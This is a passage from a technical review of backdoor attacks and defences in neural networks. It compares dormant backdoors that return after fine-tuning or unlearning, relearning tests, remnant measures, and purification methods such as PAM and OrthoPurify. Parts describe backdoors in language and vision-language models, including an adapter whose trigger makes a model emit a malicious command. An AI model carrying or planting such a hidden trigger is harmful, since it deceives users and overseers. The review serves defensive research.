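The linear theory predicts that ASR should level off, because recovery stops changing the weights once the model fits the clean data. Sha and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they adapted CIFAR-100 networks to new classes, but in their case the backdoor was fading rather than returning. Features in a real network can keep changing after accuracy has settled, so ASR could still rise later.

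### Backdoors designed to return

An attacker can prepare a network so that ordinary fine-tuning activates its backdoor. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) developed such an attack after noticing that fine-tuning often partly reactivated ordinary backdoors in networks they had trained to ignore the trigger. They give no figures for that observation, but the table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the networks they deliberately prepared, before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

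| Network | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | BadNets | 0.07% → 94.07% | 0.46% → 32.70% |
| ResNet18 | SSBA | 0.27% → 84.65% | 0.04% → 82.16% |
| VGG16 | BadNets | 0.04% → 93.23% | 0.18% → 27.00% |
| VGG16 | SSBA | 0.60% → 48.54% | 0.12% → 71.51% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | BadNets | 0.49% → 86.13% | 0.34% → 0.04% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SSBA | 0.38% → 58.17% | 0.26% → 16.52% |

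These increases are too large to be explained by ordinary error. The effect was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet. It failed completely in one case there, although ASR reached nearly 30% when Shin and Park fine-tuned all the layers. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning more layers sometimes kept ASR below 10%. An owner therefore can't predict from the dormant network alone whether an update will activate the backdoor.

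A defender who knows the trigger may be able to detect such a backdoor, although Shin and Park argue that it could escape even then. The CIFAR-10 VGG16 with the BadNets trigger had 90.10% accuracy, so ordinary error should have produced an ASR of about 1%, but its ASR was 0.04%. A defender who tested enough triggered pictures might notice that the network gives the target answer too rarely, though few defenders know the trigger.

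Jin and colleagues extended the idea to pre-trained encoders that the user adapts to a new task. In their main test, a ResNet-50 had an ASR of 0.01% before clean fine-tuning on aerial photographs and 87.05% afterwards, averaged over five runs. The 0.01% is less impressive than it looks, because the network's accuracy on these photographs was then only 2.09%, about the same as guessing among 45 classes. The 87.05% is convincing because an older attack that failed to activate had an ASR of 2.26% after the same fine-tuning, close to the target class's share of the pictures if all classes were equally common.

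Their tests of defences show that clean training can undo a repair. Pruning the fine-tuned network reduced ASR to 20.13% and accuracy to 61.69%. Clean fine-tuning then restored accuracy to 92.38% but also raised ASR to 47.63%. A defence called MIMIC, which uses a clean encoder as a guide, brought ASR below 4% in four settings. Clean fine-tuning then raised it to between 6.70% and 47.49%, with large differences between runs. These increases are much bigger than those in Lin and colleagues' ablation. However, the attacker designed this backdoor to survive fine-tuning, so the results don't indicate how a typical backdoor would behave.

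The attacker also has to anticipate the user's task and what the target class will mean in it. With an encoder prepared for photographs of house numbers, the flip rate was 45.22% on that task but 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits. A specialised defence, CLIP-Inspector, detected all five attacked models built on the image encoder CLIP and reduced their attack success rate to 2.15%.

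Language models are vulnerable too. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which a backdoor stayed hidden in a base model until a user fine-tuned the model on harmless data. The method did not work as well when Jin and colleagues adapted it to their aerial-photograph test. The backdoor was already active before fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 97.25%, and fine-tuning reduced that rate to 22.40%.

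### Activation by deleting training data

Deleting training data can also activate a prepared backdoor. Machine unlearning updates a trained model to remove the influence of particular records, for example after a privacy request. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who contributes correctly labelled pictures to a training set and later asks the model's owner to unlearn some of them. The backdoor stays dormant until the deletion. The paper demonstrates the attack on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with several unlearning algorithms.

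This is a weaker case of a backdoor returning by itself, because the attacker both supplies the records and requests their deletion. The same effect seems unlikely to occur by accident. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), which presents an earlier attack of this kind, unlearning hardly changed the attack success rate unless the attacker had selected the data for that purpose.

### When clean data contains the trigger

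Most triggers are absent from clean data, but Lee and colleagues studied an attack whose trigger is a pattern that many ordinary pictures already contain. They tested whether distillation on clean ImageNet photographs passes the backdoor to a new network. In distillation, a student network learns from a teacher network's answers as well as from the true labels.

The students' ASR was below 1% with four conventional triggers, but between 94.83% and 98.96% with the naturally occurring patterns. The students started without the teacher's weights, so they learned the behaviour from the teacher's answers to unaltered pictures. When Lee and colleagues distilled on 50 ImageNet classes that included the target class, ASR was at least 94.68%, but it was 0% when they left the target class out.

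Ordinary tests partly reveal this backdoor, because the teacher gives the attacker's answer to some clean pictures. The ResNet-50 teachers had 73.12% and 74.62% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 76.74% for a network without a backdoor. An owner with a comparable network that has no backdoor could notice the difference.

Clean fine-tuning should work better against this backdoor than distillation does, because its labels don't come from the backdoored network. A picture that contains the pattern but has its true label contradicts the attacker's rule. In the two-feature example, the input (1, 0.5) contradicted the rule in this way, and correcting the network's mistake on it removed the backdoor. The owner loses this protection if they use the old network to label new pictures, since some of those labels will be the attacker's.

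## How fast does the behaviour return when a few triggered examples reappear?

A relearning test trains a purified model on a few triggered examples and measures how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) rises. That speed needs to be compared with how quickly a model learns the backdoor for the first time, because enough triggered examples will plant a backdoor in any model. Psychologists have long studied memory in a similar way, by measuring how much faster a person learns a forgotten list the second time.

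The toy network with the response a × b shows why. In the repaired version a is 0 and b is 5, while in the network that never had a backdoor a is 0 and b is 0.1. Suppose each training step on a patched picture adds 0.01 × b to a and 0.01 × a to b. The repaired network's response reaches 1 after 4 steps. The other network needs 302 steps because both of its numbers start at or near 0. After 400 steps both networks would have a working backdoor, so a researcher who tested only the repaired one would see what looked like a revival, even though the same training also creates a backdoor in a network that never had one.

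The test therefore has to use so few triggered examples that a control model that never had the backdoor barely learns from them. The control also has to be fine-tuned on the same examples, with the same learning rate and number of epochs.

### SEAM's revival experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested whether SEAM's effect would survive later training on contaminated data. They applied SEAM to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks of four designs, then fine-tuned the networks on 10,000 images from the original training set, with the trigger in 1% to 9% of the images. When more than 4% of the images carried the trigger, the attack success rate was at least 89%. They conclude that an attacker would have to contaminate more than 4% of an owner's fine-tuning data to revive the backdoor, which they consider unlikely.

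Reviving the backdoor took about 400 triggered pictures, or 4% of 10,000, and a similar share can plant a backdoor from scratch. Zhu and colleagues planted one in a VGG-16 with triggers on 5% of its training pictures, and Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks at rates as low as 0.1%. The revival experiment has no reported control, so it can't distinguish revival from fresh learning. If clean networks also needed about 400 triggered pictures, the result would be compatible with complete removal. That would be more than SEAM's developers claim, since they describe it as disabling backdoors rather than fully removing them.

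Zhu and colleagues could have used the four clean networks they had already put through SEAM as a control. Fine-tuning them on the same contaminated pictures would have shown how much of the 89% was new learning.

Smaller doses would also have been more informative. When Zhu and colleagues contaminated SEAM's recovery data instead, 1% was enough to lower Fidelity sharply. But SEAM had scrambled the network's answers just before that training, which may have made the network unusually easy to influence.

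### Retuning with one to ten triggered pictures

Min and colleagues designed a much stricter test, which they call the retuning attack. They fine-tuned purified CIFAR-10 networks for five epochs on 1,000 pictures. Five of these contained the trigger for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent attack, in each case less than 1% of the triggered pictures that originally planted the backdoor. The rest were clean, to keep the network's accuracy from falling. Each result is an average over three runs.

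They tested five existing removal methods. Two, sharpness-aware fine-tuning and feature shift tuning, are forms of clean fine-tuning. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) deletes neurons that are abnormally sensitive to small disturbances. I-BAU trains the network to give correct answers on pictures altered to fool it. BTI tries to reconstruct the trigger, then trains the network on correctly labelled pictures containing the reconstruction.

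All five methods looked successful before retuning, with an ASR below 6% for every attack. The table shows ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 networks with an original poisoning rate of 5%.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
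| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% | 87.3% |
| Feature shift tuning | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Min and colleagues report that ASR rose by an average of about 82 points for ANP and 85 for feature shift tuning, apparently over a wider range of datasets and networks. In the setting shown here, feature shift tuning did worse than its average, with a rise of 93 points.

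Training used each triggered picture once per epoch, so the BadNets backdoor returned in full after 25 exposures to the patch, and the Blended backdoor after five. Clean accuracy barely changed. In the BadNets network treated with feature shift tuning, it went from 93.89% before the attack to 93.92% afterwards, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

The control matters most for the Blended attack, because a single triggered picture raised a clean network's attack success rate (ASR) from 0.9% to 8.1%. A small rise in a purified network would therefore have been weak evidence that the backdoor had survived. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the purified networks were far above the control's level. At 10%, the weakest return was again for Blended, after sharpness-aware fine-tuning, but its ASR of 32.2% was still about four times the control's.

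One weakness of the control is that it never went through a removal method. Pruning or heavy fine-tuning might make any network easier to poison, whether or not it once had a backdoor. A stricter experiment would apply ANP to a clean network, then retune it on the same pictures. The gap in the table is so wide that any such effect probably explains little of it, but it could matter for a method whose results were closer to the control's.

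Min and colleagues also chose the number of triggered pictures separately for each attack to keep the clean network's ASR low, so the columns are not comparable. The 100% for BadNets and the 68.6% to 94.0% for SSBA don't show that BadNets leaves a stronger remnant, because the two tests used different numbers of pictures and different triggers.

Zhu and colleagues, a separate group, later reported the same pattern in their 2026 analysis of backdoor unlearning. They ran the retuning attack on networks purified with BTI, ANP and a third method, which trains on deliberately altered images. The attack success rate rose above 80% in most cases, while clean networks strongly resisted the same attack.

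Min and colleagues did not test SEAM. Their result for feature shift tuning suggests that SEAM may be vulnerable, because both methods mainly change the later part of the network and can leave early trigger detectors in place. But SEAM disrupts the later layers much more, which might destroy connections that feature shift tuning preserves. A retuning test with a handful of pictures would be needed to find out.

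### What exact purification achieves

Exact purification, which assumes that the defender knows the real trigger, did keep the backdoor from returning. Min and colleagues added the trigger to 10% of the pictures in their fine-tuning set, kept the true labels, and trained for 20 epochs, so the network learned to label a cat as a cat even when the picture contained the trigger. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.34% after this treatment and rose only to 2.22% after retuning on a few triggered examples. A control network that had never been backdoored reached 2.73% after the same retuning.

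The result was similar in other settings. With a poisoning rate of 10%, the average attack success rate (ASR) after retuning was 3.02%, and in two larger architectures it was 3.25% and 2.18%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the test used 10 to 35 triggered images, ASR never exceeded 2%.

Exact purification is impractical because defenders seldom know the trigger, but it is a useful reference point. It fine-tunes a backdoored network, and the backdoor did not come back. So a network that has once learned a backdoor does not always relearn it quickly, and additional fine-tuning does not always make a network easy to poison.

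BTI uses almost the same procedure, but with a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one, and its average ASR after retuning was 92.1%. Its ASR before retuning was at most 2.64%, so the usual measurement did not reveal this difference. Min and colleagues conclude that current reconstructions miss some of the features the backdoor relies on. They attribute the wider difference between exact purification and the other methods to how far each moves the network from its backdoored weights, and they build an improved method on that idea.

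On these figures, exact purification meets the standard for removal, since the purified network learned no more from the triggered pictures than a clean one did. But both networks stayed close to zero, so the test can't show which would have learned faster from 20 or 50 pictures. Exact purification also trains the network to ignore the trigger, which a clean network has not been trained to do. Some of the purified network's resistance may come from this training, and parts of the old backdoor may remain. Testing with more triggered pictures would help to show which network learns faster, but not whether the backdoor is fully gone.

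The gap between purified and clean networks matters most to an owner when contamination is light. With only five patched pictures, as in the BadNets test, perfect removal would protect the owner. But if the owner fine-tuned on 1,000 pictures from the same source as the original training data, and 5% were patched, the network would see about 50 patched pictures. That could be enough to plant a backdoor even in a clean network, so perfect removal might not protect the owner.

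### Models that handle language

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* varied the number of poisoned examples, which none of the retuning tests did. It trained defended versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers in text about images, on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Versions treated with two pruning methods regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 samples. A version treated with the paper's own method, which deletes the weight directions the backdoor uses, regained it much more slowly.

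The comparison supports the claim that the new method leaves less of the backdoor behind than pruning does. It doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that an attacker would have to build the backdoor from scratch. The comparison includes an undefended model but no model that was never backdoored, so it doesn't show how many samples a clean LLaVA would need to learn the backdoor.

Fu and Gao, who include several controls, ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They trained an adapter on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, in which a trigger resembling a programmer's comment led the model to output a malicious command. Their edit removes the one direction in each layer's part of the adapter along which the trigger changes the output most. Across 240 requests with various endings, this lowered the attack success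 rate from 60.4% to zero.

For the relearning test, the researchers merged the edited adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table also lists the loss on those examples during the first epoch, which is lower when the model assigns the attacker's text a higher probability.

| Starting point | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs | First-epoch loss |
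|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter, one direction removed | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Poisoned adapter, six directions removed at both ends | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Poisoned adapter, output set to zero | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

The loss is more sensitive than ASR because it doesn't jump from 0% to 100%. If it is the usual average of −log p over the pieces of text in each answer, a loss of 0.399 means a typical probability of 67% per piece, and a loss of 2.270 means about 10%. The purified model therefore already assigned the attacker's command a fairly high probability during the first epoch, even though it had stopped producing the command.

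Setting the adapter's output to zero is the closest thing here to a known case of removal. The whole backdoor was in the adapter, so zeroing its output leaves only the base model, and the zeroed model and the base model learned the backdoor at practically the same rate. But zeroing discards everything useful in the adapter too. Removing six directions at both ends of the adapter's calculations also kept the backdoor from returning in the first epoch. The loss after this removal, 1.981, was still somewhat below the base model's, so the model may have kept a slight head start that the ASR was too coarse to show.

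Fu and Gao also show that how fast the behaviour returns depends on how much of the trigger's effect on the adapter remains. They removed directions in six successive rounds and repeated the test after each. After one epoch, ASR was 100% with 58% of the effect left, 41.7% with 23% left, and zero with 12% left. In another control, they randomly rotated the poisoned adapter's directions without changing its overall size. The head start vanished, so it came from the particular pattern of the weights, not their size.

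Most of these percentages come from 12 test requests, so each request is worth 8.3 points. A larger version with 50 requests and three runs gave the same ordering: 100% after one epoch for a purified adapter, zero for the base model, and 42.0% after two epochs for the adapter trained on harmless data. The purified adapter in that version came from a different attack with three triggers, and its first-epoch loss of 1.649 suggests a smaller head start.

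Control results also differ between behaviours. When the planted behaviour was a Chinese phishing message instead of a command, the base model's attack success rate (ASR) was already 25.0% after one epoch. The purified model still reached 100%, but using the 0% control result from the command experiment would have overstated the difference between the two models.

### Had the harmless adapter ever been poisoned?

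The adapter trained on harmless data resisted the five examples better than the base model did. This would be strong evidence that clean re-training can remove a backdoor if the adapter had started with one, but Fu and Gao's description leaves that unclear. They call it a "100% clean adapter", but they also list it with runs they call "clean retrain" and don't specify what those runs started from.

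Fu and Gao's figures suggest that these runs started from a fresh adapter instead of the poisoned one. The smallest run used only 50 harmless examples, and its first-epoch loss on the poisoned examples was 2.265, almost identical to the base model's 2.270. A poisoned adapter should have produced a far lower loss. Even after Fu and Gao added enough random noise to more than double the poisoned adapter's size, the loss was only 0.057 or 0.073, depending on the kind of noise. Training on 50 harmless examples is very unlikely to have raised the loss to almost exactly the base model's level.

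The harmless adapter was therefore almost certainly a control that had never been backdoored. Fu and Gao seem to use "clean retraining" to mean discarding the suspect adapter and training a new one. This removes the backdoor, which was entirely in the old adapter, but it doesn't show what further clean training of the same adapter would do. Fu and Gao cite earlier work by Luong and Chen, who found that ordinary clean fine-tuning fails to make such adapters forget a backdoor.

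### A measure of savings

Relearning tests would be easier to compare if researchers reported how many triggered examples each model needs, instead of the ASR at one fixed number. A simple measure would be

savings = (triggered examples the control needs) / (triggered examples the purified model needs)

Each count is the smallest number of triggered examples that brings ASR to a level chosen in advance, such as 50%, under the same training schedule. Savings of 1 would mean that the purified model relearns no faster than the control, which is the standard for removal. A higher value would mean suppression. A value below 1 would mean that the purified model is harder to poison than the control.

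The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation and don't come from any experiment.

| Triggered examples | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of purified model (invented) | 12% | 55% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| ASR of control (invented) | 1% | 1% | 6% | 21% | 58% |

The purified model first exceeds 50% with 5 examples and the control with 40, so savings are 40 / 5 = 8. An attacker would need only an eighth as many triggered examples to bring the behaviour back as to plant it afresh. Testing only with 40 examples would have made the two models look much more alike, with the purified model at 100% and the control at 58%.

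Published results give only rough limits on this ratio. In Min and colleagues' BadNets test, five patched pictures were enough to restore the backdoor in networks treated with ANP, I-BAU, BTI and the two forms of fine-tuning, but not enough to create it in a clean network, so savings for those five methods were above 1. Savings could be as low as 1.2 if the purified networks needed all five pictures and a clean network needs only six, or 6 or more if a single picture would have revived the backdoor. Fu and Gao kept the number of examples at five and varied the epochs, so their results show a faster return but not how many examples it saves. For SEAM, the number of pictures a clean network needs is missing.

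The ratio also depends on details that researchers would have to report. More epochs or a higher learning rate lets a model learn from fewer examples, and may help the control more than the purified model. With only one or two triggered pictures, the result could depend on which pictures were chosen, so researchers need to repeat the test with several random draws. A removal method that damages a network's general ability to learn would lower savings without removing the behaviour. The best protection against mistaking this damage for removal is to put the control through the same method and check that both models can still learn an unrelated new task equally fast.

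## What remains inside the network, and what makes removal last?

A purified network that relearns its backdoor from five pictures must still contain something that a clean network lacks. Relearning tests don't show what it is or where in the network it is. Zhu and colleagues, who revived dormant backdoors with altered triggers in 2024, looked for it in neuron activity. Min and colleagues looked for it in the weights and based a removal method on what they found.

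### Neurons that still respond to the trigger

Zhu and colleagues' backdoor existence coefficient measures how much of a backdoor survives a defence. It compares the backdoored network, the same network after the defence, and a clean network.

The calculation starts by finding the neurons that respond to the trigger in the backdoored network. It uses an existing measure, which Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, define for each neuron as

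trigger-activated change = average of (activity with the trigger − activity without it)

The average runs over many pictures, and calculating it requires the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues then record how the selected neurons respond to triggered pictures in all three networks. They use centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure that SEAM's developers used, to compare the responses. For each layer, they calculate the backdoored network's similarity to the defended network (S_defended) and to the clean network (S_clean).

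The last step rescales these numbers so that the backdoored network scores 1 and the clean network scores 0:

coefficient = average over layers of (S_defended − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

As a hypothetical example, a layer with an S_defended of 0.9 and an S_clean of 0.4 would score 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high even where the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero. They plot the values and compare the defences in words. The table lists those comparisons next to the average ASR over seven attacks on a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

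| Defence | ASR, original trigger | Coefficient | ASR, altered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.80% | Relatively low | 84.77% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 4.35% | Relatively low | 95.97% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 2.09% | Relatively low | 91.48% |
| Feature shift tuning | 2.40% | Notably high | 96.49% |

Like I-BAU, shared adversarial unlearning trains the network on pictures altered to fool it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training affects the neurons involved in the backdoor, while feature shift tuning mostly resets the final layer. That fits the toy network, whose response to the patch is a × b, if feature shift tuning changes a but largely preserves b, the strength of detection. It also fits feature shift tuning's poor results in the relearning test.

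### A live backdoor or an unused detector?

A high coefficient shows that neurons still react to the trigger in a similar way, but not that this reaction can still change the network's answer. In the toy network, a repair that set a to 0 and left b at 5 would score close to 1, even though the detector would no longer affect the answer.

Centred kernel alignment is also unaffected by the strength of a layer's responses. If a defence reduced them all to a tenth of their size, the score would stay the same, and could still be 1, because its numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

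The choice of clean network may also inflate the scores. A defended network starts from the backdoored one, so its neurons mostly keep their old roles. If the clean network was trained separately, its neurons in the same positions may do something unrelated. Part of the gap between S_defended and S_clean would then reflect the defended network's starting point, and even a complete removal might score well above 0. Exact purification retrains the backdoored network on the real trigger with true labels, and it resists relearning. Its coefficient would help to settle this, but Zhu and colleagues did not include exact purification among their defences.

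Still, the coefficient has some predictive value. For most attacks, Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation between a defence's coefficient and the ASR of altered triggers against it. But they tested only six defences, so each correlation is based on very few data points, and the averages in the table don't follow the pattern closely. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, for example, has a relatively low coefficient, but altered triggers succeed against it almost as often as against feature shift tuning.

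An altered trigger that works is better evidence of a live backdoor than neural activity is. Changing the trigger doesn't change any weights, so the new trigger can work only if the network still connects some response to the attacker's answer. In the toy network, if a were exactly 0, changing the patch would have no effect.

### Altered triggers against clean networks

Min and colleagues found that altered triggers raised the attack success rate (ASR) of purified CIFAR-10 networks by an average of 66.13 percentage points. Small changes to an input can also fool clean networks, so a rise in ASR counts as revival of the hidden behaviour only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in a clean network.

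In Min and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate (ASR) on clean networks stayed low, partly because they had added a penalty to keep it low. But the same changes to the pictures also had little effect on purified networks without the original trigger. An ordinary adversarial example would not need the trigger, so this supports the view that part of the backdoor remained. Changes developed against one removal method had an average ASR of 32.1% on networks purified by other methods, which suggests that different methods leave similar remnants.

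The result of Zhu and colleagues' control is less clear. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of altered triggers, averaged over attacks. For the defended networks, the rate is also averaged over defences.

| Network and data | Never backdoored | Defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 points |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 points |
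| PreAct-ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 points |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 points |

For the first row, Zhu and colleagues report that altering the trigger raised the defended networks' ASR by 76.94 points. Most of that rise is weak evidence that backdoors survived, since altered triggers also reached 85% on networks that never had a backdoor. When the attacker could query the network but not see its weights, the CIFAR-10 figures were even closer, at 59.93% for defended networks and 56.98% for clean ones.

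The defended networks were more vulnerable in every row, so the results support some revival, most clearly on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, both figures are near 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. Tighter limits on how much the trigger could change might have separated the two groups better.

I-BAU's results are hard to interpret. Its average ASR of 84.77% is no higher than the clean networks' 85.00%, but that average includes an ASR of 21.78% for one attack, Input-aware, and the other six average about 95%. I-BAU also trains networks to resist altered pictures, which could hide a remnant from this test, and Min and colleagues' relearning test easily detected one.

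In slides for their conference talk, Zhu and colleagues report that a working trigger is easier and quicker to find when the search starts from the original one. They also report that the altered trigger activates the network in much the same way as the original, and quite differently from a general adversarial attack. Both findings suggest that the altered trigger revives the old backdoor rather than exploiting an ordinary adversarial weakness. But the findings concern defended networks, and they don't show how much of the 93.92% depends on the old backdoor.

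### Mixing two sets of weights

Min and colleagues also asked how far each removal method had moved the network from its backdoored weights. Linear mode connectivity, the technique they used, tests the networks on a straight line between two sets of weights:

weights at t = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × purified weights

The interpolated network is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the purified one at t = 1. At t = 0.3, each weight is 70% of its backdoored value plus 30% of its purified value. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered pictures at many values of t shows where the backdoor starts working again as t decreases from 1.

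With the usual removal methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% in mixtures that were more than half backdoored. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% in those mixtures until the backdoored share exceeded about 80%, when the backdoor came back. Clean accuracy hardly changed across the mixtures, so the low ASR was not caused by damage to the network.

Min and colleagues conclude that the backdoored and purified networks lie in separate low-loss regions with a barrier between them. ASR is near 100% in the backdoored network and near zero in the purified ones, so it has to change somewhere between them, and where it changes is more informative than the barrier's existence. They also drew lines from the exactly purified network to those purified by other methods, and ASR stayed low along each line. All the purified networks therefore seem to share one region, with the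 exactly purified network deeper inside it.

The toy network shows how two repairs can give the same ASR but different curves. The network answers "airplane" whenever a × b exceeds 1, and the backdoored weights are a = 1 and b = 5. One repair lowers a to 0 and leaves b unchanged. Mixing the repaired and backdoored weights then gives a response of 5 × (1 − t), where t is the repaired share, so the backdoor works once the backdoored share exceeds 20%. Another repair lowers a to −4, where the patch counts strongly against "airplane". Its mixtures have a response of 5 × (1 − 5t), so the backdoor returns only above a backdoored share of 84%. An ordinary ASR test would not distinguish the two repaired networks, because the patch no longer makes either of them answer "airplane".

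### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is Min and colleagues' attempt to get the same distance without knowing the trigger. It trains on clean pictures and on pictures with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all with their true labels. BTI trains on the same kinds of picture, but PAM calculates each gradient at a different point. If W₀ is the backdoored network and W the current one, each step is

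1. shifted weights = W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖
2. new W = W − learning rate × (gradient of the loss at the shifted weights)

The shift moves the weights a distance ρ back towards those of the backdoored network, where the backdoor is more active. Pictures with the reconstructed trigger cause larger errors at the shifted weights, so training continues even after the current network gives the right answers. Suppose the shift raises a by 0.9 in the toy network. Training at the current weights would stop at a = 0, but training at the shifted weights stops only when a + 0.9 = 0, so a ends at −0.9.

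Sharpness-aware fine-tuning also takes its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that most increases the loss. Min and colleagues tested whether combining it with BTI would work just as well. After the model relearned on a few triggered pictures, the attack success rate was between 92.01% and 100%, so shifting towards the backdoored weights seems to matter.

For a ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate, PAM left an average attack success rate of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after relearning. For BTI, which used its reconstructed triggers but no shift, the rate after relearning was 92.1%. The table gives averages for five settings, all with a 5% poisoning rate. The control is a network that never had a backdoor and went through the same relearning.

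| Setting | Accuracy, before → after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after relearning | Control after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57% → 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14% → 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.79% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60% → 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 3.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83% → 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.85% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10% → 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 1.36% |

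PAM comes close to the control in the first four settings, but individual attacks vary more. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, BadNets returned to 3.90%, compared with 0.20% in the control, and the label-consistent attack to 8.31%, compared with 1.33%. Blended was lower than the control, at 2.69% compared with 8.12%.

PAM's results are weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where average ASR after relearning was 7.48% and accuracy fell by almost five points. Min and colleagues nevertheless summarise PAM as keeping average ASR below 4.5% after relearning on all three datasets, with a loss of about two points of accuracy. For SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, ASR returned to 14.26%, while the control reached 2.72%.

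The step size ρ controls how much accuracy the defender gives up. Min and colleagues varied it for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10:

| Step size ρ | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Step sizes of 0.3 and 0.5 look almost equally good before relearning, but afterwards one has nearly four times the ASR of the other. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack could not match the step size to it. They suggest choosing a step size that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed floor, such as 92%. The largest step in the table that meets this floor is 0.7, which would have worked well here.

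PAM also depends on how well BTI reconstructs the triggers. BTI alone brought ASR below 6% in all these settings, so its reconstructions captured enough of each backdoor to suppress it. If a reconstruction looked nothing like the real trigger, PAM would have little to train against, no matter how large the step.

### Deleting the directions a backdoor uses

OrthoPurify, which *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* introduced in October 2026, edits the weights directly. It suits models that someone has fine-tuned from published weights, because the defender can subtract the published weights from the suspect ones and examine only the difference:

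update = suspect weights − published weights

The same decomposition that Doan and colleagues used for overlap splits each table in the update into perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. OrthoPurify keeps the ten strongest. It then fine-tunes the published model for eight steps on 64 clean examples, which is enough to show which directions harmless training would use, and compares the two sets. In the main analysis, most directions in the backdoored update lay within 30 degrees of the harmless ones, but one was more than 70 degrees away for every attack. OrthoPurify treats any direction beyond 50 degrees as part of the backdoor and deletes it:

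purified weights = suspect weights − update × D Dᵀ

The columns of D are the deleted directions. Multiplying by D Dᵀ picks out the part of the update that lies along them, and the rest stays as it was.

This treatment reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for all six attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in both captioning and question answering. Ordinary clean fine-tuning left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks on LLaVA's captioning task. The treatment usually left the model as useful as before, but it lowered the question-answering score of a LLaVA model that had never been backdoored from 71.03 to 66.93.

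The paper also measures how much of the update's squared size along the suspect directions survives each defence. OrthoPurify left at most 17%, while the other methods left at least 93%. This comparison favours OrthoPurify almost by definition, since it deletes directions chosen in the same way. An experiment that varied which directions were deleted is more convincing. For BadNets on LLaVA, deleting three suspect directions reduced ASR to 0%, deleting three random ones left it at an average of 70.7%, and deleting the three closest to harmless training left it at 83.79%.

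However, the suspect directions contain only part of the backdoor. When the researchers kept only those directions from the update, the attack success rate (ASR) was low. For two attacks, WaNet and ISSBA, deleting the directions closest to harmless training also brought ASR to zero, but it damaged the captions more. The backdoor therefore relies on weights that the main task also uses, and OrthoPurify leaves these in place.

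OrthoPurify slows relearning, but some of the backdoor may remain. The relearning test did not include a model that had never been backdoored, but another experiment did. In that experiment, with the backdoor in the vision encoder, OrthoPurify cut the attack success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%, still above the clean model's 2.73%.

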